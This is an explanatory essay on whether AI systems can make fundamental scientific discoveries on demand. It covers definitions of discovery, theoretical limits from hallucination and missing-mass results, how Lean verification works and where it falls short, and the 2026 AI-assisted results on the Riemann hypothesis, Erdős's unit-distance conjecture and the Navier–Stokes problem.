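# Whether AI can produce fundamental scientific results on demand, and where general chatbots fall short on open research questions

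## What it means to discover something on demand

Researchers have tried to automate scientific discovery since the 1970s. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a philosophical survey of the field, traces the effort back to programs such as BACON, which searched measurements of two variables for a simple numerical law linking them. Most of the attention now goes to large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and code and produce text in reply to a request. In 2026 such models settled, or helped people settle, mathematical questions that had been open for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers.

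A further issue is whether someone can give an AI system an open question and count on getting the answer. A question is open if nobody has yet published a correct answer. An answer is fundamental if experts in the field judge that it settles a long-standing question or changes what many other researchers can do. "Discovery" and "on demand" are harder to define, and much of the disagreement about AI in science comes from people using these words differently.

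### Four meanings of discovery

Retrieval, the most modest of the four, means returning an answer that already exists, either in the data a model learned from or in documents it can look up. According to Jedlička, Robin, a biomedical system made of several cooperating AI programs, analysed hundreds of papers in about 30 minutes, work that its developers estimated would take people 294 hours. Retrieval can save a laboratory weeks, and it can look like discovery to a reader who did not know the answer already existed.

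Rediscovery, which means reaching a known answer without access to it, is easy to confuse with retrieval. It is a good test of ability if the system really had no access to the answer. *Kosmos* (2025) describes a research system of the same name and reports seven findings. Three of these reproduced results from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that the system did not open while it ran. However, a preprint could still be in the model's training data.

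The next case is optimisation, in which people define a space of possible answers and a way of scoring them, and a program searches for high scores. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts to Ask the Questions* (2025), the physicist Mario Krenn, who builds such programs, pictures all possible physics experiments as points in one space, with some fantastic new microscope or gravitational-wave detector at an unknown location. The program may find something new and valuable there, but people decided beforehand what counts as a candidate and what counts as better.

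Answering a question that people have posed usually requires more, since nobody has laid out the possible arguments in advance. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians who examined the solution found that it connected elementary geometry with algebraic number theory, a link Jedlička describes as unexpected.

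Finally, a discoverer may pose the question and form the concept needed to answer it. Einstein did this when he proposed that gravity results from the curvature of spacetime, since nobody had set him the problem in those terms. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) argues that this ability is separate from answering questions and perhaps rarer, and that current AI gets little practice at it because training and benchmarks reward answers to questions someone else has chosen. It proposes measuring the ability by backtesting, in which a system generates questions from the evidence available before a given date and researchers check what became of those questions in the later literature.

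An astronomy pilot of that method, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), found that a language model working alone performed poorly. Later papers engaged with 92–98% of its questions, but the questions were vague. Only 5% concerned particular objects rather than whole classes of object, compared with 95–100% for programs that searched the evidence for structural patterns. After an adjustment for vagueness, the model's foresight was within a few points of questions filled in at random from a template. One of the pattern-searching programs contained no language model and still did better at finding questions that later research resolved. The pilot covered one prompting strategy, one family of models and one field, and the paper does not claim that language models cannot originate questions in principle.

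So far the successes cluster in the middle of this range. In the summer of 2026, Jedlička judged that AI had done best on highly specific problems that already existed within established frameworks. The Riemann proof, which came a few months later, fits that description because Riemann had posed the problem himself.

### Chatbots, agents and unreleased models

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, developers hide parts of a huge body of writing, have the model predict what is missing, and adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. They then fine-tune the model for particular uses, such as following instructions, and in recent models they also reward correct answers to problems that a computer can check. *Advancing the Scientific Method with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model writes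 by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating. The user steers the output through the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it starts.

A conversation does not normally change the numbers a model learned in training. Jedlička lists the lack of robust learning after release among the main limits of current systems. Every model therefore has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training data contains nothing. A model can still use later work if somebody pastes it into the prompt or gives the model a search tool. The cutoff matters for testing because a model without search cannot be remembering a result that first appeared after that date.

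People mostly use general models, which are trained on broad text for many tasks, as chatbots. The model replies to a message, then does nothing until the next one. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, using tools such as code execution or literature search for many steps without human input. A single run of *Kosmos* can last 12 hours and involves, on average, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. The distinction isn't sharp, since several companies now sell chatbots with research modes that behave like agents for a while.

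Access matters as much as running time. Some of the most striking results have come from models that only their developers can use. Outsiders cannot run such a model on new problems to see how often it fails, so its successes are good evidence of what AI can do but rather weak evidence of what a subscriber will get from a chatbot.

### Five conditions

In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner, an employee of the AI company Anthropic who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of its model Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that all the important zeros of the zeta function, which encode how the primes are distributed, lie on one vertical line. Claude did not prove it, but it raised the proven minimum proportion of those zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. To count as discovery on demand, a result like this would have to meet five more conditions.

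1. Someone names the result before the attempt. Otherwise any interesting by-product counts as a success. Sumner asked for the Riemann hypothesis and got a different theorem.
2. Someone counts all the attempts, failures included, so that a success rate exists: problems solved divided by problems attempted. Claude first went through 650 ideas, none of which worked, and found the new bound only after Sumner told it to try again. But those were ideas about one problem. To get a success rate one would also need to know how many other open problems people had given the model, and Anthropic gave no such figure.
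3. The cost is known. The two sessions used 31 million tokens of output. A model that nobody can buy has no list price, so this is hard to turn into money, and it leaves out the time of the experts who read the result.
4. The delay is known. The successful session ran for a day and a half, with Claude coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Expert review took additional time.
5. Someone or something reliable checks the answer. Here the case is strong. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the paper, two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice, and Claude and another employee produced a version that a computer could check.

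By these standards, Sumner got a real discovery, but he could not have got it on demand. Anthropic had written that it did not expect the techniques in the August result to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. In November, Levent Alpöge, one of the two mathematicians who had validated that result, announced a full proof found with Claude.

The checking condition is also the one on which the sciences differ most. A verifier is any procedure that decides whether a proposed answer is right. The verifier for a theorem can be a computer program that finishes within a day, but a proposed drug has to go through a series of experiments and trials, and faster reasoning can't eliminate the wait for their results.

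### What Lean certifies

Lean, the verifier behind many of the 2026 results in mathematics, is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that a computer checks every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. New proofs can cite nearly 300,000 theorems from a shared library called mathlib.

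In Lean, elaborate software helps to find and write a proof, and a much smaller program, the kernel, only checks it. According to the Lean documentation, bugs in the proof-writing tools therefore do not threaten the soundness of the system. This suits language models well, because the kernel will reject every wrong proof a model produces on the way to a correct one.

The kernel is software, and AI agents have proved very good at finding bugs in it. After two post-mortems on such bugs in August 2026, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean would come with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that it is consistent if set theory is. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under heavy human supervision. Several independently written programs would now all have to accept a false theorem for it to go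 undetected.

None of this guarantees that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem states that for any exponent n of 3 or more, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A straightforward two-line version in Lean allows any "natural number", which in Lean includes zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, this version is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it. The dangerous errors are instead small mistakes in a definition that make a hard theorem easy to prove. According to the Lean manual, the system can establish that a statement has a proof, but "not whether it is the intended statement".

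When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but by Xena's count the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered these main theorems, but a reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that it did.

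The remedy is to settle the statement first. With a tool called comparator, a trusted person writes down the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the software then tests whether a submitted proof establishes exactly that theorem, including every definition it uses. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), compared that statement with Alpöge's theorem using two independent tools, ran the proof through several checkers, and certified all 17 million lines a day after he released them. The company Axiom has also formalised the classification of finite simple groups, but the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Xena reports not having met anyone who claims to have checked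 the hardest of these definitions carefully.

Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem is new or important, or whether anybody understands it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

### Instrument or discoverer

If a machine produces a result that no person fully understands, who discovered it? One answer is that AI is an instrument, like a microscope, and that discoveries belong to the people who use it. Cosmos Institute's *Science Needs Scientists* places AI in the history of scientific tools and borrows the term "phase change" for the radical shift a new instrument can cause. On this view, even an instrument that transforms a field need not be credited with a discovery.

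RAND's June 2025 commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* granted that AI had already achieved huge breakthroughs, such as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure, but classed them as essentially computational results that a sceptic could attribute to "souped-up supercomputers". It said a new concept that people could grasp once they heard it in words, like Darwin's natural selection, would be more convincing. It found no such concept from a language model, doubted that an indisputable one would come soon, and expected several years of argument over how much credit a model deserved.

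That was before the results of 2026, and the forecast now looks half right. The commentary named pure mathematics as the most likely field for a breakthrough, because a computer can verify a theorem. The breakthroughs did come there, but sooner than predicted. The argument over credit continued. Alpöge wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude", in a statement reproduced in Yates (2026), *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search out of a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude.

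The case for calling AI a discoverer rests on how little the human sometimes contributes. Jedlička argues that a scientist's part can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Sumner did even less, choosing the problem and then mostly sending encouragement like "keep going". It is hard to say he discovered the new bound the way an astronomer discovers a moon through a telescope. Someone who sees AI as an instrument could answer that the credit belongs to the number theorists whose papers Claude combined. That seems partly right, but human mathematicians also build on earlier papers and still get credit for combining them.

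Authorship rules do not settle whether an AI made a discovery, because they are based on responsibility. In February 2026, four theoretical physicists published a paper whose key breakthrough they attribute to ChatGPT, and they listed an OpenAI employee as co-author on its behalf. The repository that hosts the paper does not accept a language model as an author because a program cannot take responsibility for the contents, the Morning Star reported.

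Other critics think the dispute over credit overrates what the machine has produced. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians should be able to understand and share a proof, and that 17 million lines of code do not meet that standard. Habits in the field are already moving away from that standard. In September, the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before writing it up in a form anyone could follow.

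Zhang and colleagues set a stricter standard in May 2025, defining fundamental science as the discovery of new principles or laws, and found that AI's impact on it had been limited so far. Their judgement also predates the results of 2026, but those results overturn it less than one might expect. Mathematicians had long been proving theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis was true. The proof turned that assumption into a fact, which is an enormous achievement, but people will only learn whether it also contains a new principle by working out what the code does.

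## Theoretical arguments about whether language models can find new truths

In a narrow sense, a language model can produce truths that nobody has written down, even though it learns from existing text. A typical model gives every possible string of words some probability, and those strings include every theorem and physical theory that fits on the page, along with every falsehood. The interesting theoretical work is therefore about how often a model's new statements are true, and whether anyone can pick out the true ones.

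### The missing mass

Suppose a model learns from a random sample of 1,000 statements, 200 of which occur only once. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the same source is not in the sample. A standard estimate, called Good–Turing, divides the number of statements that occur exactly once by the sample size, which gives 20% here. This works because a statement removed at random has a 20% chance of being one that occurred only once, in which case the other 999 do not contain it. Drawing another statement from the source is much like putting the removed one back, so the chance that it is new should be about the same.

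*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this to language models. A monofact is a fact that occurs exactly once in the training data, and the monofact rate is the share of the training data made up of such facts. The paper concentrates on arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A model cannot work out a fact of this kind if it is missing from the training data.

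The argument also relies on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she predicts a 30% chance. Similarly, if a text generator is calibrated, the statements it produces with a probability of one in a million each also have an average probability of one in a million in the source. Training a model to predict text well pushes it towards calibration.

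1. Statements the model has never seen make up about 20% of the source.
2. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to unseen statements. If it gave them none, it would overstate the familiar ones by 20 percentage points in total.
3. Assume that nothing in the training data separates unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. The model then has to spread its 20% over both.
4. Falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, since there are far more lunches nobody ate than lunches somebody did. Nearly all of the 20% lands on falsehoods.

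A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. With a million documents the last term is 0.7 percentage points, and the term before it is negligible if falsehoods are plentiful enough. A perfectly calibrated model with a monofact rate of 20% would then get at least 19% of such statements wrong.

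Kalai and Vempala's result does not mean that every model must hallucinate. They note that further training can reduce hallucination, but makes the model less calibrated. They also find no statistical reason for models to make errors about systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, because a model can learn the rule. Theorems follow from axioms, unlike arbitrary facts such as what someone ate for lunch, so the result has little direct bearing on mathematics.

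Giving up calibration has limited benefits. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. Under similar assumptions, they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, and that more training data alone cannot prevent this. However, their framework counts a statement as true only if the source could have produced it, so a correct theorem that the source would never contain counts as a hallucination. This definition is awkward for studying discovery.

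Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan have a more encouraging result about an algorithm that sees valid strings from an unknown language and gets no feedback on its mistakes. The algorithm may never identify the language, but it can eventually generate new strings that all belong to that language. Whether a model can say new true things therefore depends heavily on whether the unseen truths share some structure with the seen ones.

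### From errors to discoveries

A discovery is also absent from the training data, so it must come from the same missing mass as the errors. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the third step above almost rules out discovery, because if all unseen statements look equally likely to be true and the true ones are extremely rare, no learning algorithm can find them much better than chance.

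A relaxed version of the assumption singles out a set of statements, called the frontier, that the training data makes plausible but does not settle. Given the data, the probability that each frontier statement is true lies between two constants, α and β. Statements beyond the frontier are still arbitrary.

If a model's frontier statements are true with average probability γ, it makes γ/(1−γ) discoveries for every frontier hallucination. That is one discovery per error at γ = 1/2, and one for every nine errors at γ = 1/10. A model can improve this ratio by staying close to what is already known, but its discoveries will then be incremental.

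The monofact rate limits how much a model can discover in total. Ignoring miscalibration and sampling error, the expected share of frontier truths in a model's output is at most β times the monofact rate and at least α(1−ρ) times that rate, where ρ is the share of new statements that fall beyond the frontier. With a monofact rate of 20%, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the share lies between 1% and 10%, so even at the upper bound most of the output is something else. These inputs are invented. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are difficult to estimate in practice, so nobody can use the formula to predict how often a given chatbot will discover something.

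They could test the link with monofacts. They took two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, and trained them further on data sets whose monofact rate ranged from 0 to 100%.

In the materials task, the model receives a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure with the atoms' identities removed, and must name the exact formula. A monofact here is a combination of elements that occurs once in the training set. The training examples came from a November 2024 snapshot of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. In the genetics task, the model must find the single edit to a 200-letter stretch of DNA that changes the DNA's activity in three cell types by specified amounts. That data set came out in October 2024. The two models have knowledge cutoffs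 in June and August 2024, before either test set was available.

Success rose with the monofact rate in both tasks and for both models. For gpt-oss-20b on materials, with 16 tries per question, the exact-match rate rose from 21.3% with no monofacts to 22.5% when half the examples were monofacts and 27.8% when all were. The effect persisted when the researchers held the number of different element combinations fixed, so variety alone does not explain it. It disappeared when they repeated the training data three or five times, which made calibration worse at high monofact rates.

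Miao and Kearns had earlier reduced hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating models so that they concentrated on well-learned facts (*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, 2025). Together, the two papers suggest that some ways of making a chatbot more reliable about known facts could make it worse at finding new ones. This is speculative, because the repetition experiment covered one model on one task, and the extra passes improved discovery when monofacts were scarce.

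The materials result also supports the theory less than it appears to. The theory predicts that more monofacts will make a model say more new things, some right and some wrong. This happened on held-out materials from the 2024 snapshot. But on the 2025 materials, 98–99% of the model's output was new at every monofact rate, and the gain came from right formulas replacing wrong ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the two snapshots and note that their theorem need not apply there.

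The task is also easier than answering an open question because the prompt includes a crystal structure taken from the material the model has to name. Without that structure, the best success rate fell from 27.8% to 20.6%. A formula that is new to a database may also already be known to chemists.

### Generating and checking

Experimenters have to know the answer already to count 16 tries as a success when any one of them is right. Someone with an open question doesn't have the answer, so they have to work out which try is right.

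A model that is usually wrong can still be likely to produce a right proposal if it makes enough of them. If 1% of its proposals are right and the proposals are independent, the chance that 100 of them are all wrong is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one is right is therefore about 63%, and it rises to about 95% with 300 proposals.

Repeated tries by one model are not independent, because they share the same blind spots. An average success rate of 1% can also combine very different rates on different problems. Suppose a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the other 99. On a problem picked at random, 100 tries then have a 1% chance of success, the same as a single try. If the model can never solve half the problems and solves the other half on 2% of tries, 100 tries have about a 43% chance of success.

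Uzunoglu and colleagues measured how much a model repeats itself. When the prompt gave only the chemical elements, gpt-oss-20b produced an average of 13.67 different formulas in 16 tries. When the prompt included a complete chain of reasoning written by a stronger model that had the answer, the average fell to 1.39. Repetition was harmless there, since 97.3% of the questions got a right answer. On an open question, a model can repeat a wrong answer just as consistently, and then the extra tries add almost nothing.

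The checker matters even more than the number of tries. If 100 of 10,000 proposals are right, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones will accept 90 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so only about 15% of what it accepts is right. If it accepts 0.01% of wrong answers instead, it will accept about one wrong answer alongside the 90 right ones. The table also shows a harder problem, where one proposal in 10,000 is right.

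| Proposals that are right | Wrong answers the checker passes | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 47% |

A checker that is good enough for easy questions can be useless for hard ones, which people most want answered. Lean avoids most of this problem in mathematics, because it accepts a wrong proof only if its software has a bug. Search systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve similarly rely on automatic scoring of the model's proposals.

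Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Discovery Models* that a model's judgment of its own proposals is unreliable where discoveries are made. A model gives high probability to candidates that resemble what it has learned, but that probability may not reflect how well a new molecule binds to its target. When each check is an experiment that takes time and money, choosing which candidates to check becomes a large part of the problem.

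One system pairs a language model, which proposes candidates, with a statistical model that predicts each candidate's score from earlier tests and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The system uses its limited tests on candidates that look either promising or informative. After 200 evaluations in an antibody-design task, its average binding energy was 18.2% lower (lower is better) than that of a language model that only reflected on earlier results. In a molecular-design task with several goals, the combination beat both the language model alone and a standard statistical search by more than 60%. The gain from adding a separate model to judge candidates suggests that proposing them was not the only bottleneck.

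### When reasoning cannot decide

For some questions no check exists yet, and reasoning cannot supply one. Suppose two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, give the same probability to all the data D that anyone has collected. Bayes' rule states that

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

The first fraction on the right equals 1, so the data do not change the relative odds of the two hypotheses. Thinking longer about the same data will not help a system choose between them, unless it finds that one hypothesis contradicts itself or did not fit the data after all.

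Mercury's orbit, for example, shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) recounts that astronomers trusted Newton enough to blame an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. In 1915, Einstein's new theory of gravity explained the shift without the planet. Vulcan could also have produced the shift if it had the right mass and position, so astronomers could not choose between the two explanations from the shift alone. Einstein's theory also predicted how much the Sun would bend passing starlight, and Arthur Eddington measured that bending during an eclipse a few years later.

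Ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, posed a similar problem. In 1887 Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. Asimov Press's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that moving objects shrink just enough to hide the effect, while Einstein later explained the same result differently.

Human scientists face this limit as much as AI does. They can use reasoning to find a prediction on which two theories disagree and to design a measurement that would distinguish between them, and a chatbot could be very useful for both tasks. But somebody still has to build the instrument or run the experiment.

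### Recombination and new concepts

The missing-mass papers assume that the set of possible statements is fixed in advance. A separate worry is that language models only rearrange ideas from their training data, and that the most important science needs ideas nobody has had.

In a 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI model*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf disputed a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He had been an excellent student but then a mediocre researcher, and he thinks the two require different skills. Exams reward finding answers that someone else already has, whereas Copernicus had to reject nearly everything he had been taught. Wolf argues that language models mostly fill gaps between things people already know, and that developers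 train them to be obedient rather than to question what they have been taught.

Wolf also wrote that language models had not yet generated new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. Results from 2026 have made that claim out of date. His main thesis is harder to refute, because he expected AI to produce proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians and said in advance that they would not count. In mathematics, he asked for a link between unrelated fields that opens a new area of research. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture linked distant fields, but it will take years to learn whether it opens a new area.

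Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more precise version of this argument. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction derives consequences from given rules, induction finds a rule in many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He argues that language models are good at induction and rapidly getting good at deduction, but cannot do abduction.

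Zahavy's case study is general relativity. Newton's theory fitted the evidence almost perfectly, with Mercury's orbit the only known anomaly, so a program seeking a better fit to the data would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein started instead by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same. Zahavy accepts that a current model, given Einstein's physical assumptions of 1915, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. But he doubts that it could come up with those assumptions without a simulated world in which it can act and observe the consequences.

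I think (as a reader of the physics literature might) that this is too quick as a claim about what is impossible.

The history of one discovery shows how Einstein reached the idea, but a system without a body might reach it another way. Zahavy himself grants that an AI could notice the conflict between a constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time, which special relativity resolved. Einstein, too, recombined ideas, taking the mathematics of curved space from existing geometry with the help of his friend Marcel Grossmann.

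Experiments on simpler physics have had mixed results. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report that draws on a feature in Nature, Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something from them, but it produced a different, wrong law for each system and never found the single law of gravity behind them. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), however, reports that neural networks can recover correct theories from data, in agreement with the textbooks, even when they have more internal variables than they need. This counts against the claim that machines cannot form concepts at all, but these were rediscoveries, and the researchers knew which data to supply and what a correct theory would look like.

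Mullainathan does not think the orbit result settles the question for language models. 张 reports that he regards the unit-distance disproof as a genuine conceptual advance, because the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions instead of searching by brute force. He adds that the disproof still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. The difference between recombining ideas and forming concepts therefore looks like one of degree, and nobody has proposed a precise boundary between them.

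Part of the gap may also reflect what people have chosen to build. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that physics moved from predicting patterns to laws such as Kepler's, and then to theories based on general principles. Prominent AI work has gone the other way, from programs that searched for explicit equations to predictors such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, which can be very accurate without explaining much. Shalyt and colleagues think that AI equipped to use symmetry, simplicity and new mathematics could move towards proposing theories.

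### The Einstein test and models trained on old text

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a test in which a language model is trained only on what people knew by 1911, to see whether it can come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) proposed a broader version, in which an AI system has to rediscover known breakthroughs independently.

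To run this test, researchers have to train a new model from scratch on old documents, as several groups have done. They cannot simply ask a current chatbot to pretend that the year is 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that such a prompt does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly linked to the question.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity. 张 reports that Hla gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not build on the suggestion. It mostly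 failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

Even a success would have been hard to interpret. The model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes extra training on observations that 19th-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay. People chose those observations with hindsight, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many unexplained observations mattered. According to Zahavy, the elevator experiment was itself the difficult step.

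The opposite danger is that modern knowledge leaks into the model. Nick Levine and colleagues built talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, according to *Introducing talkie*. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that the team avoided using modern AI tools to read the scanned pages because they can insert present-day facts into old text. Even so, 张 reports that the model sometimes correctly answered questions about the 1950s. Misdated documents are one likely cause.

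*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to measure such leaks in TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff, and others like it. The researchers compiled 2,344 historical events from between 1700 and 2025 and asked the models about each. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff points to leakage. They also measured how well each model predicted descriptions of the events, and predictions began to get worse around the cutoff, as they should. But an event list cannot rule out every leak, because a modern footnote on relativity could spoil the Einstein test without helping a model answer questions about historical events.

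These failures are weak evidence about what today's best models could do, because the historical models are small. Talkie was among the largest of them in September 2026, and its developers next aimed to build a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could not have proved the theorems of 2026 either, although it was trained on far more modern mathematics than anyone in 1911 had read.

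## The record in mathematics and theoretical computer science

Most of the famous open questions that AI has answered so far are in mathematics. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled, or helped people settle, two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and half of a third, along with two conjectures that had stood for about 80 years. Some of these cases began with someone who wanted one particular theorem. In others, a company gave its model a long list of problems and published whatever results it produced.

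### Unit distances and the Jacobian conjecture

If n points in a plane form a suitably scaled square grid, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of such pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. On 20 May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes the result as an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a δ that the mathematician Will Sawin later put at 0.014.

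OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that the model found this theorem during an evaluation before release, so no customer had requested it. OpenAI then sent the proof privately to outside mathematicians, nine of whom verified it and wrote a 19-page companion paper. The checking therefore relied entirely on experts, who also did some of the explaining. One mathematician objected, in a comment reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, that the model's paper failed to cite closely related ideas in the literature.

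The Jacobian conjecture, proposed in 1939, concerns maps that move points in space according to polynomial formulas. If such a map changes volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, it can be undone near any given point. The conjecture says that a single set of polynomial formulas then undoes it everywhere. By July, someone using Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, had found a counterexample in three dimensions, which also makes the conjecture false in every higher dimension. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in a digest that month that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. To verify it, a reader only has to calculate how the map changes volume and check that two different points land in the same place.

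### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. They treat a fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the equations have solutions in a generalised sense, but nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity, or blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

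OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company solved the problem. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had resolved two Millennium problems, so they set the new model to work on all six Millennium problems that were still open and on a few other important problems.

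1. The researchers divided the agents into groups. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
2. Different groups received different versions of the problem. The official statement has four, labelled A to D. Proving A or B would show that the fluid always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down.
3. Other agents worked on easier problems. One concerned the Euler equations, which are what remains of Navier–Stokes without viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that a fluid obeying these equations can blow up with no outside force.
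4. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through.
5. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

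That group had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce a version that Lean accepted. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. It shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps its energy finite.

The proof also needs a smooth external force on the fluid. Versions C and D of the official problem allow one, so the proof resolves the problem as the institute posed it. It leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an external force, the case covered by versions A and B.

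OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems. The programmer Simon Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that this would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price, were used on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's actual cost could be quite different.

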